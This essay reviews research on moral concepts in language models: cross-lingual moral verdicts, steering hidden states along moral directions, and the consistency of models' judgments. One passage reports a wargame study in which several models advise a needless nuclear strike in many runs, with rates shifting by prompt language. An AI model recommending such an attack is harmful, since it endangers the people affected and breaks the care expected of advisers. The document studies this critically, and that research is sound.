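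A comparison for moral concepts would need a baseline, because two tables from the same language also differ. *Double Trouble* (2026) uses one when it compares English-only models with bilingual models. It aligns each pair of models by a rotation, measures changes in the cosines among concepts separately from changes in position, and checks whether the disagreement exceeds that between separate training runs of English-only models. For native moral texts, researchers could take the baseline from two independent collections in each language. If the two English directions for fairness had a cosine of 0.5 with each other and the two Chinese ones 0.4, the correction for noise used earlier would raise a cosine of 0.3 between the languages to about 0.67. An apparent cultural gap may therefore be mostly a difference between texts. Researchers could correct the correlation between whole tables in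 the same way, using the correlation between two tables from the same language.

Yu and colleagues note that relations among moral values vary between human societies, so even a reliable difference between the English and Chinese tables would not in itself be an error. To judge whether a model's Chinese table is accurate, we would have to compare it with how Chinese speakers relate the concepts.

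## What models decide when the language changes

A model could represent care and fairness the same way in English and Hindi and still judge an act wrong in one language and acceptable in the other. Several research groups have therefore compared models' moral judgments across languages, without looking at hidden states.

A verdict can change with the language for three reasons. The model may have different moral concepts in the two languages, so that loyalty covers duties to parents in one and only promises to friends in the other. It may have the same concepts but weight them differently. Or it may be less skilled in one language and misread the story or the instructions. As a rough formula,

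tendency to condemn = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Here x₁ is how strongly the model registers one concern in the story, such as harm, w₁ is the weight it gives that concern, and b is how severe the model is in general. Different concepts would change the x's, different weighting would change the w's or b, and weaker skill would add error. The x's and w's affect verdicts only through products such as w₁x₁. If harm counts for less in Hindi, the model may be registering it less strongly or giving it less weight, and the verdicts would look the same either way. Studies of verdicts can therefore find errors and changes in severity, but they cannot show that the concepts themselves differ.

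### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used four sets of questions. MoralExceptQA, which has 148 stories about breaking a rule, and the much larger ETHICS have judgments made in English, and CMoralEval has judgments made in Chinese. They machine-translated these three sets into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, people judged the dilemmas natively in each language, and the researchers used 194 items per language. The models had to reason step by step in the language of the question and give a verdict in a fixed format.

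The score is weighted F1. For each possible verdict, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that match people's judgments, and recall is the share of people's uses of it that the model reproduces. Then

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and the weighted version averages the F1 scores of the verdicts in proportion to how often people gave each one. Perfect agreement scores 1. With two possible verdicts, flipping a coin scores about 0.5. Always giving the same verdict scores only 0.33 if people split evenly, because F1 is 2/3 for that verdict and 0 for the other.

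On the native judgments, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that models score highest in English even when neither translation nor English judgments can explain the lead. The native set supports this conclusion. They also cite the Chinese set, but the models did no better than guessing on it, averaging only about 0.51 even in Russian and English, the best languages.

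The Hindi average is well below what random guessing would score. Moral disagreement could produce this score only if the models regularly chose the opposite of what Hindi speakers chose, and the results for individual models make that unlikely.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
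| Gemma-4 26B | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Two Llama models do about as well in Hindi as in English, while the other eleven models score between 0.13 and 0.35 in Hindi. A model that always gave the same answer would score near 0.33. A model could score 0.13 by always picking an option that people chose 29% of the time, or by giving many unreadable answers, if these count as errors. An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently match most Hindi speakers' judgments, so the low average probably reflects failures to answer properly more than different values. Counting the constant and unreadable answers would test this.

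In one of the paper's examples, the model also seems to make a plain mistake. Someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model accepts this explanation in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish and gives no readable verdict in Hindi. In Arabic it calls the decision unreasonable because the trainer can no longer train effectively, even though that is a reason to stop.

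Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, provide better evidence about skill. To keep American details such as Thanksgiving out of Korean or Hindi dilemmas, they had a language model adapt English dilemmas to each culture instead of translating them literally, and native speakers revised the results. Each dilemma comes with a description of a character's values and asks what that character would find acceptable, so the right answer does not depend on the model's own values. Three small models averaged 64 to 69 points out of 100 in English, Chinese and Spanish, but only 53 to 55 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. Clumsier adaptations may explain some of the gap, but on questions of this kind it points mainly to weaker comprehension. Weaker skill may also explain why Agarwal and Choudhury's Hindi instructions about honesty and justice barely affected GPT-5-mini.

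### Reasons and moral wording

Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons behind the verdicts, using explanations from Qwen3.5-27B. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated how much each explanation drew on each of ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarian reasons, which judge acts by their effects on overall welfare, made up the largest share in five languages, at 38 to 56%. In Hindi, reasons based on duties and rules made up the largest share, at 38%. An expert who rated 20 English and 20 Hindi explanations mostly agreed with Llama's ratings. Farid and colleagues conclude that reasoning varies less across languages than verdicts do.

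The prompts may have produced much of this agreement. For one part of ETHICS, the model was told to judge by the greatest overall welfare, and for another it was asked about duties. Repeating the same instructions in six languages would make the reasons similar, whatever the model would have said without them. Questions that name no moral framework would be a fairer test. The comparison is also between one model's reasons and the verdicts of 13 models.

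To see whether moral wording predicts verdicts, Farid and colleagues scored each translated story with a dictionary that rates how strongly words suggest each of five foundations. They then fitted a regression, which finds the coefficients that best predict the model's verdicts:

tendency to permit = a + b₁·care + b₂·fairness + b₃·loyalty + b₄·authority + b₅·sanctity

A positive b₁ means the model permits acts more often when the story contains more care-related wording and the other four scores stay the same. b₁ was positive in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but not in Hindi or Spanish. In Hindi, loyalty wording made permission more likely (+1.15) and sanctity wording made it less likely (−1.58). In Spanish, fairness wording made permission less likely and authority wording made it more likely.

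On the native dilemmas, care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. Fairness had a negative coefficient in English and a positive one in Spanish. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no foundation had a detectable effect.

Care may still matter in native dilemmas despite this contrast, because the second regression measures something else. It predicts a choice between two actions from people's scores on a moral questionnaire, not from the wording of the story. If the more caring action is sometimes listed first and sometimes second, the effects of care will cancel out. The translated sets supplied about 44,000 decisions per language, whereas 13 models answering 194 items supply about 2,500, so the error ranges would be about four times as wide even if all the decisions were independent. The dictionary also adds noise. When the researchers translated it into each language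 and back, its similarity to the original ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic.

They also compared answers from OLMo-2 32B with its training text. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were in passages copied from that text, and the share was equally low for right and wrong answers, so copied verdicts probably don't explain the differences between languages. The sources of the matching documents varied by language, with a general web crawl supplying over 90% of them for English but only 18% for Russian. Different sources could teach a model different weights or leave it with weaker skills, so this result fits either explanation.

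### Separating the question from the reasoning

When a model reads a story in Chinese and also reasons in Chinese, either step could change its verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two separately. They used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from CMoralEval to the same form. Nine models judged each story in English and in Chinese, once with an instruction to reason in English and once with an instruction to reason in Chinese. The Chinese model Ernie condemned the following shares of the Reddit authors:

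| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

The effect of the reasoning language is the average change along the rows, (21.2 + 26.5)/2, or about 24 points. The effect of the story language is the average change down the columns, (2.5 + 2.8)/2, or about 3 points.

Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, the paper reports average effects of 7.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for story language on Reddit, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese set. Averages calculated from the paper's rates for each model are different, at 11.3 and 7.2 points on Reddit and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese set. The factor of two is therefore rough, but reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of averages. Its effect was also larger when Li, Kang and De Bie repeated the Reddit test with Google Translate.

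Individual verdicts changed more than the overall rate did. On Reddit, changing the story language reversed about 18% of verdicts, and so did changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese set, the figures were 16% and 13%. The overall rate moves only by the difference between the share of verdicts that become harsher and the share that become more lenient. Changing the story language moved verdicts in both directions, and these changes largely canceled out. Changing the reasoning language had a clearer direction, with 68% of the reversals on Reddit going from blame to excuse when the model switched to reasoning in Chinese. Some stories are borderline, and their verdicts might flip after any rewording, so measuring how many reversals are due to language would require paraphrasing the stories within one language.

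Part of the effect attributed to reasoning language may come from the instructions, which told the model to be a native speaker who thinks only in English or only in Chinese. Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English about the Chinese versions of the second set, yet it condemned 43.6% of those authors under that instruction and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. Being told to act as a native English speaker apparently made it harsher even while it reasoned in Chinese. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instructions, the effects were closer together, at 5.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for story language. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, measured in characters. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have reasoned less.

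To find out what had changed, Li, Kang and De Bie had five language models score how far each story's author acted on each moral foundation. They then fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·care + β₂·equality + …

where p is the chance that the model condemns the author. The order of the coefficients stayed similar across the language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, while the constant β₀ moved a good deal. For Ernie on Reddit it fell from 0.218 with everything in English to −0.939 with everything in Chinese. If a story scores zero on every foundation, that lowers the chance of condemnation from 55% to 28%.

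This is the best evidence that models keep similar priorities across languages but judge more or less severely. It does not establish that the concepts are the same, because each coefficient combines how strongly the model registers a concern with how much weight it gives it. Seven coefficients can also have a rank correlation of 0.88 even when several have changed rank.

Individual cases can look more like a difference in values. In one Reddit story, a woman asks her visiting sister and brother-in-law not to shower together. In English, the model blames her for imposing a needless rule on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it excuses her because homeowners may set rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. The paper's conclusion treats such cases as evidence of "genuinely different moral frameworks", although its discussion says models do not adopt a different framework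 in Chinese. The researchers picked the cases for their large shifts, so the regression is a better guide to what usually happens. The model may also have assumed the family was in China and applied the same respect for local custom that it would apply in English.

### More capable models

If weak language skill caused most of the divergence, better models would diverge less, and they often do. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models voted on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. Mistral refused to answer 42% of the questions in Romansh, which has few speakers.

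Skill does not fully explain why models' answers change with the language. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) put value-laden multiple-choice questions to more than thirty models and found that larger models with instruction training were more consistent overall. But on certain questions, even the consistent models gave answers that depended on the language. A small test from March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, suggests which topics these might be. GPT-5.4 and Claude models rated how good various things are for society. Arabic prompts generally lowered the ratings of homosexuality and abortion and raised those of religion, while ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality changed little. Poor comprehension is unlikely to produce such a selective pattern. The models could be weighing values differently in Arabic, or giving the answers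 they predict an Arabic-speaking user wants to hear.

The largest shift appears in Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* Nine models advised a fictional country with nuclear weapons on the last move of a game. It could destroy a rival that had only conventional forces and could not retaliate against a launch. In one version the country was already winning, so the strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and of the reasoning separately:

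| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

By the same calculation as before, reasoning language changes the launch rate by 64.5 points and prompt language by 21.5. But adding the instruction to reason in English raised the rate for English prompts from 40% to 93%, so here too the instruction itself has a large effect.

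The prompt mentioned no civilians or ethics, yet moral words appeared in 80% of Sonnet's Japanese answers in this version and 43% of its English ones. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral words and in 11 of the 17 without them. This suggests that the same concern can come up in either language but does so more often in Japanese. The comparison is rough, because Touchent wrote the word lists after reading the answers, and the list in one language may match more than the list in another.

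Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain the restraint, but the experiment does not test this. The effect was also not general. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and every French and Portuguese run. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. English was sometimes the more cautious language. When neither side was ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 30% of Portuguese runs and never in English.

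Differences are smaller in ordinary use. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* analyzed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three versions of Claude. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, the study found that Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of it. These differences concern emphasis in advice more than verdicts about right and wrong. The Decoder points out that a Claude model also labeled the values, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that the labeling depended on the language.

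### Testing for different concepts

The evidence for different concepts is the weakest of the three, partly because these experiments collect verdicts. Researchers could test for different concepts more directly by asking a model, in each language, what kind of wrong an act is. They could describe an official who takes a bribe and a son who neglects his parents, and ask whether each act is unfair, disloyal or harmful. If the model sorted the same acts differently in Chinese and English while showing that it understood the facts in both, different weights could not easily explain the result, because the model was not asked how bad the acts are. Having bilingual speakers sort the same acts would show whether the difference also exists in people. The answers could still reflect only how people use moral words in each language, so researchers would also have to compare the model's hidden states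 for the acts themselves.

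## What happens when a moral direction is pushed

A linear probe can separate betrayals from neutral sentences perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the model's answers. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, gives this as its reason for following probes with steering. Suppose that an answer depends on the hidden state h only through the product a·h, where the later layers determine the arrow a. Pushing h a distance α along a concept direction v changes this product by

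a·(h + αv) − a·h = α(a·v)

If a and v are perpendicular, the answer stays the same however hard we push along v. If the answer changes, the later layers respond to v. They might still make little use of v when processing ordinary text, because a push can create hidden states that no text would produce.

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for a direction that separates languages, using the formula

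h′ = h − [(h − μ)·v] v

where μ is an average hidden state. Afterwards every text has the same score along v, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. If a model without its loyalty direction still condemned betrayals as before, it could evidently do so by other means.

### How hard to push

Yu and colleagues add αv to the hidden state of a prompt's last token. The same α is a large push in a model with short hidden states and a slight one in a model with long ones, so they express the strength as

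ρ = α / (average length of the hidden states at that layer)

and measure the average on 10,000 web documents. They use values of ρ from −0.20 to 0.20, where a negative push should suppress the foundation. If v is perpendicular to the hidden state, the strongest push lengthens the state by only 2% and turns it by about 11 degrees.

The same push is large along v itself. If a hidden state's length were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its typical score along any one direction would be 1/√4096, or 1.6% of its length, and a push of 20% would be about 13 times that. Real hidden states are spread less evenly, so the factor for a moral direction may well be smaller. Hu, Zeng and colleagues, whose English and Chinese probes were described earlier, measure pushes in a more natural unit. They subtract the average hidden state for a foundation's vices from the average for its virtues and don't rescale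 the result, so a push of strength 1 equals the distance from average vice to average virtue.

### Questionnaire scores under steering

Yu and colleagues tested their directions on Atari and colleagues' moral questionnaire. Instead of letting the model write an answer, they took its probability p(t) for each rating t from 1 to 5 and computed the expected rating

S = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 5·p(5)

For every model, foundation and layer, the researchers fitted a straight line to the score at seven strengths of the push, including zero. They kept the layers where the line sloped upward and explained at least 90% of the variance, then chose the layer with the steepest line. They found such a layer for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, all except care and authority in the instruct version of Qwen3-30B.

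The pushes did little damage to general ability. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, pushes of up to 0.20 lowered accuracy by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models that Yu and colleagues checked, and by less than one point in nine of them. The result for one of those nine, the instruct version of Qwen3-30B, is uninformative because the model scored only 26% before any push, and guessing gives 25%.

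Random directions might have passed the 68-of-70 test almost as often. The scores involve no random sampling, so they respond smoothly to a push, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. That leaves mainly the sign of the slope to test, and every layer offers another chance to get it right. A random direction would raise a given score at about half of all layers. With only five independent layers, at least one slope would be positive with a probability of

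1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%

which is also the share that Yu and colleagues found. The sizes of the slopes could be better evidence, but they report no slopes for random directions to compare them with.

Searching over layers is reasonable because the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the best place to push it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for stable moral reasoning at layer 63 of a Llama model, where a probe worked best, and found that the direction had the most effect when added at layer 6. Splitting the questionnaire's items in two, as suggested earlier for the Reddit posts, would remove much of the bias.

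Instruction training raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. A slope of 1.42 means that the strongest push raises the score by about 0.28 points. But in all four Qwen pairs, the instruct model's slope was between a quarter and half of the base model's.

The Qwen result may reflect more decided answers and not a weaker role for moral directions. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each rating and converts these into probabilities. If a push changes the logit of rating t at a rate of gₜ, the expected rating changes at a rate of

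the sum over t of p(t) · (t − S) · gₜ

When a model puts nearly all its probability on one rating, every term is close to zero, so the score hardly moves even if the push changes the logits a lot. Comparing the changes in the logits would show whether Qwen's instruct models really respond less.

### Pushing ten sparse features

A direction for care averages over many kinds of sentence, so Yu and colleagues also looked for narrower components. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as

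h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a sparse feature, fᵢ is its strength in this text, and b is constant. The autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have about 131,000 features each, but use only about 64 per token, which encourages each feature to specialize.

At a given layer, Yu and colleagues took the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to each foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 described the web texts that activated each feature most, and human experts corrected about 8% of the descriptions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report, care splits into physical suffering and emotional distress. The physical-suffering feature responds to graphic accounts, such as one of rabbits dying from maggots. The feature they cite for emotional distress is doubtful, because their table lists it under authority and describes it as organizational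 management. The table does list a care feature for collective tragedies such as school shootings.

Several features look more like topics than values. One authority feature in the Llama model responds to job titles containing "assistant", and one care feature in the Qwen model responds to descriptions of low-calorie food. No feature matched loyalty with high confidence, which Yu and colleagues attribute to their limited sample of web texts.

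To steer with the features, Yu and colleagues added the ten directions together and scaled the sum to length 1. In 17 of 20 combinations of four models and five foundations, steering with this sum moved the questionnaire score more than steering with the foundation's whole direction did. The gain was especially clear for loyalty and authority in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the whole directions had little effect. They suggest that instruction training merged the model's representation of social norms with signals about compliance. If so, subtracting the convention scenarios would remove part of the signal.

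A narrower push can also be more effective because more of its length lies along the part of the direction that affects the answers. Suppose that a share q of the whole direction's squared length lies along an arrow u that affects the answers, and that the rest has no effect. Pushing along u alone is then 1/√q times as effective as an equally long push along the whole direction. A line fitted to the 20 pairs of slopes rises by 2.57 for each unit of the whole direction's slope. If we take that as the typical gain, q would be about 0.15.

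But pushing the ten features also disturbs the model more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowers the MMLU score by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.6 for the whole directions over the same range of strengths. Some of the larger shift in moral ratings may come from this general disturbance. Pushing ten random features would help to measure how much.

### Does a push spread to neighboring concepts?

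If the angles between moral directions matter to the model, a push along one of them should affect its neighbors in a predictable way. In OLMo-2 1B, as we saw, a push of one unit along loyalty also moves the hidden state 0.33 units along authority, but only 0.25 along care. Suppose that the model's answers about each foundation j depend only on the score along its own direction, with a sensitivity of sⱼ. Pushing a distance α along direction i then shifts the answers about j by

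α · sⱼ · cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

If all the sensitivities were equal, pushing loyalty would move answers about authority 0.329/0.250, or about 1.3, times as much as answers about care.

The sensitivities differ widely, though. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues found that a unit push along care raised the care score by 0.239, while a unit push along authority raised the authority score by only 0.041. If we combine these figures with the OLMo cosines as an illustration, a unit push along loyalty would raise the care score by 0.060 and the authority score by 0.013. The care score would move more than four times as much, even though the authority direction is closer to loyalty. Comparing raw shifts could therefore hide how close the directions are to each other.

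Dividing by each foundation's response to its own direction solves this problem:

(effect of pushing i on answers about j) / (effect of pushing j on answers about j) = cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The ratio should also stay the same if we swap i and j, so we could test the assumption even without measured cosines. All the pushes would have to use the same layer. Yu and colleagues' main experiment does not test the prediction, because they chose a layer separately for each foundation and report only how each push changed the matching foundation's score.

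Hu, Zeng and colleagues added the vice-to-virtue vector for each foundation to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B with a strength of 2, then measured how the probabilities from a ten-way moral probe changed. The care vector raised the probability of care's virtues by 0.113 and lowered that of its vices by 0.118. The sanctity vector had larger effects, of +0.313 and −0.188. The loyalty and fairness vectors also raised the probability of authority's virtues.

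These side effects fit the OLMo table, where authority is the nearest neighbor of loyalty and is nearly tied with loyalty as the nearest neighbor of fairness. The agreement is only in which neighbors respond. It cannot confirm that the shifts are proportional to the cosines, because the OLMo cosines come from a different model and from comparisons with neutral text rather than vices. The probe also tends to confuse authority with loyalty, which could produce the same side effect.

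Another problem arises if Hu, Zeng and colleagues read the probe at layer 17, where they took the vectors. Before any later layer is computed, pushing with a vector V at strength 2 would change a category's raw score by 2(w·V), where w is the probe's weights for that category. The table of shifts would then describe the angles between the vectors and the probe weights, not the effects of the push.

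Every vector also lowered the probability of sanctity's vices, which the paper interprets as a "universal negative pole". A component of general approval shared by all five vectors would have the same effect.

### A general push toward goodness

Hu, Zeng and colleagues also had the steered model complete short stories, and used GPT-5 to classify each completion as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The table gives the percentage of virtuous completions at four steering strengths.

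| Vector | −2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 88 | 92 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 81 | 90 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 81 | 87 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 66 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 69 | 61 |

All five vectors clearly affect what the model writes, although the loyalty vector's effect weakens at the highest strength. But a single direction from bad to good could produce similar numbers for all five foundations. To rule this out, we would need to know whether the loyalty vector changes stories about loyalty more than the care vector does.

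When Hu, Zeng and colleagues added the vectors to a prompt and asked the model to name the moral concept, its answers were not very specific either. It described the authority vector as justice and fairness, and the sanctity vector as doing good and avoiding harm. Its answers for the fairness and care vectors matched the intended foundations.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared steering vectors for utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows. They made each vector by taking a model's average hidden state under an instruction to apply the theory and subtracting its average under a neutral instruction. They then used the vectors to steer three models on eight new dilemmas, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both kinds of reasoning.

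Written instructions strongly separated the two theories, raising the requested theory's score and lowering the other's, but the vectors moved both scores in the same way. Even at the highest strength in the main experiment, the scores under the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. The two vectors sometimes produced the same answer word for word. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which overlap less than the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, did separate the two tones, so the method can detect a difference.

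If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of c, we can write them as s + d and s − d, where s is their shared part. The part that distinguishes them accounts for a fraction

‖d‖² = (1 − c) / 2

of each one's squared length. Xu and Sun measured only 5 to 8%, and found that the shared part resembles a general request to apply some ethical framework. For loyalty and authority in OLMo-2 1B, the fraction is 34%, or about 17% if noise has halved the measured cosine. The moral foundations therefore leave more room for specific effects than the two theories do. Yu and colleagues' directions may leave less room than Reblitz-Richardson's, because of their shared contrast set.

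*Steering the Language Axis* uses a random direction of the same length as the real push as its control. This control would show whether a moral direction has more effect than an arbitrary one, but a direction for general goodness would also pass, whichever moral foundation it was labelled with.

Steering well and having the right relations to other values can also come apart. Abootorabi and colleagues compared several ways of computing vectors for 20 Schwartz values. Some average the differences between hidden states, while others search directly for a vector that makes the desired answers more likely. They correlated the cosines among each method's vectors with those that Schwartz's circle predicts. These are the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

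| Method | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged differences | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Averaged differences, using sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Direct search (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Direct search (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The two groups of methods steered about equally well, so a vector can push a model toward benevolence without lying near the vector for universalism. Methods that matched the circle better also had more of the side effects that the theory predicts. This is the most direct support for the idea that angles predict side effects, but it concerns only Schwartz's values, and the methods differ in more than geometry. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹³, are too small because the calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, although they come from only 20 vectors.

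### From moral foundations to other values

Yu and colleagues also tested whether pushing a model along a moral direction changes its answers on other questionnaires. To get the direction, they subtracted the average hidden state for authority scenarios from the average for care scenarios, which cancels anything the two have in common. Pushing the model toward care and away from authority should raise its scores for universalism, benevolence and their domain, self-transcendence. The same push should lower its scores for tradition, conformity and their domain, conservation.

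The direction of change was right in 64 of 84 cases (14 models and six outcomes), or 76%. The cases are far from independent. The score for self-transcendence is the average of the scores for universalism and benevolence, and the score for conservation includes tradition and conformity. Most models also got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong:

| Correct outcomes out of six | Models |
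|---|---|
| 6 | All four Llama models, the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| 5 | The instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and 14B |
| 3 | The instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B |
| 0 to 2 | Both versions of Qwen3-30B and the base version of Mistral-7B |

Counting models is safer. Excluding the one with three correct outcomes, 10 of 13 models were mostly right. If each model had an even chance of being mostly right, 10 or more would be so about 5% of the time. This count still overstates the evidence, because most of the models come in pairs that share a base model. The carry-over is plausible but not firmly established. It may also depend partly on subject matter, since both Schwartz's conformity items and the authority scenarios concern rules and obedience.

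The result for politics was worse. Pushing toward care should make a model describe itself as more liberal, but this happened in only 4 of the 14 models. Four others did not move measurably, and six moved slightly toward the conservative end. Yu and colleagues attribute this to noise from using a single question and to training that discourages models from stating political views. Such training cannot explain why both Llama base models moved the wrong way. The four correct shifts were larger than any of the six wrong ones, with slopes of 0.26 to 0.68 compared with 0.06 to 0.19, so some models may well link care with liberalism. Still, the results do not support the paper's general claim that steering recovers the known correspondence between binding foundations and conservatism.

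### Controls still missing

Reblitz-Richardson ran a few steering checks on OLMo-2 7B, measuring how much more a direction affected continuations about its own foundation than continuations about the others. Removing a direction gave a difference of −0.12 at layer 4 and −0.32 at layer 14. Adding one gave a difference that grew from 0.08 at a strength of 1 to 3.59 at a strength of 20. Subtracting the effect on other foundations removes some of the general disturbance that any push causes. Yu and colleagues' main experiment does not include this subtraction.

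Reblitz-Richardson nevertheless calls these checks preliminary, because they include no random directions and the largest effects came from pushes far outside the model's normal range. Random directions would show how large a difference arises by chance. A harder test would use directions for non-moral topics that often come up alongside loyalty, such as teams and friends.

Yu and colleagues' choice of outcome also limits their results. If a push simply made a model give higher ratings overall, its care score would rise after a care push and its loyalty score would rise after a loyalty push. They correct for this in the Schwartz questionnaire by subtracting each model's average rating, but they don't correct for it in the main moral questionnaire. Reporting all five scores after every push would reveal the problem there. Their measure also uses only the probabilities of the possible ratings,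 so the steered models never had to make a decision such as whether to keep a friend's secret or tell a customer about a repair.

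## Whether internal structure predicts consistent conduct

Researchers measure the consistency of a model's moral conduct in three main ways. They retell a story without changing what happened and count how often the model's verdict changes (the flip rate). They compare the principles a model endorses with its decisions in particular cases. They also compare its questionnaire answers with what it does in a task that involves tools or has something at stake. A consistent model that condemns a woman for repeating her friend's secret would condemn her whether she or her friend told the story. It would also endorse keeping confidences in general and keep them itself when carrying out a task.

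### How models' judgments differ from people's

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenarios from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), then compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The scenarios come from the same published collection as the 30 that Reblitz-Richardson used. The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the human ones, though all 21 models date from 2025 or earlier.

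Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. In one scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year, which is disloyal but not dishonest.

Models that rated violations of one binding foundation severely tended to do the same for the other two. Ratings for care and fairness were not strongly correlated with each other. This partly matches the theory's two groups, but a correlation across models doesn't measure the angle between two concepts inside one model. Some models may also be harsher overall, which would raise every correlation. A model's ratings can be far from the average American's and still be perfectly consistent, so this comparison of what models judge doesn't measure how consistently they judge it.

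### Verdicts when the story is retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how steady models' moral judgments are, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. In a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the story.

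| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Trivial detail changed, or one sentence added or removed | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

A remark meant to persuade can have the opposite effect. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When he added that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

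Some verdicts flip without any change, because models choose their words partly at random. On unchanged posts, three runs failed to agree 8.3% of the time, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits are mostly within this noise. But they counted a flip when one new answer differed from the most common of the three original answers, which is a less demanding test of steadiness. Suppose that a model gives its usual verdict on a post with probability 1 − q and one other verdict with probability q. Then

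chance that three runs fail to agree = 3q(1 − q)

For small q this is about 3q, while the probability that a new answer differs from the most common one is only about q. At q = 1/2 the two probabilities are 3/4 and 1/2. The right noise level is therefore between a third and two thirds of 8.3%, or roughly 3 to 6%. This means trivial edits probably change a few verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view has an effect far above either noise level.

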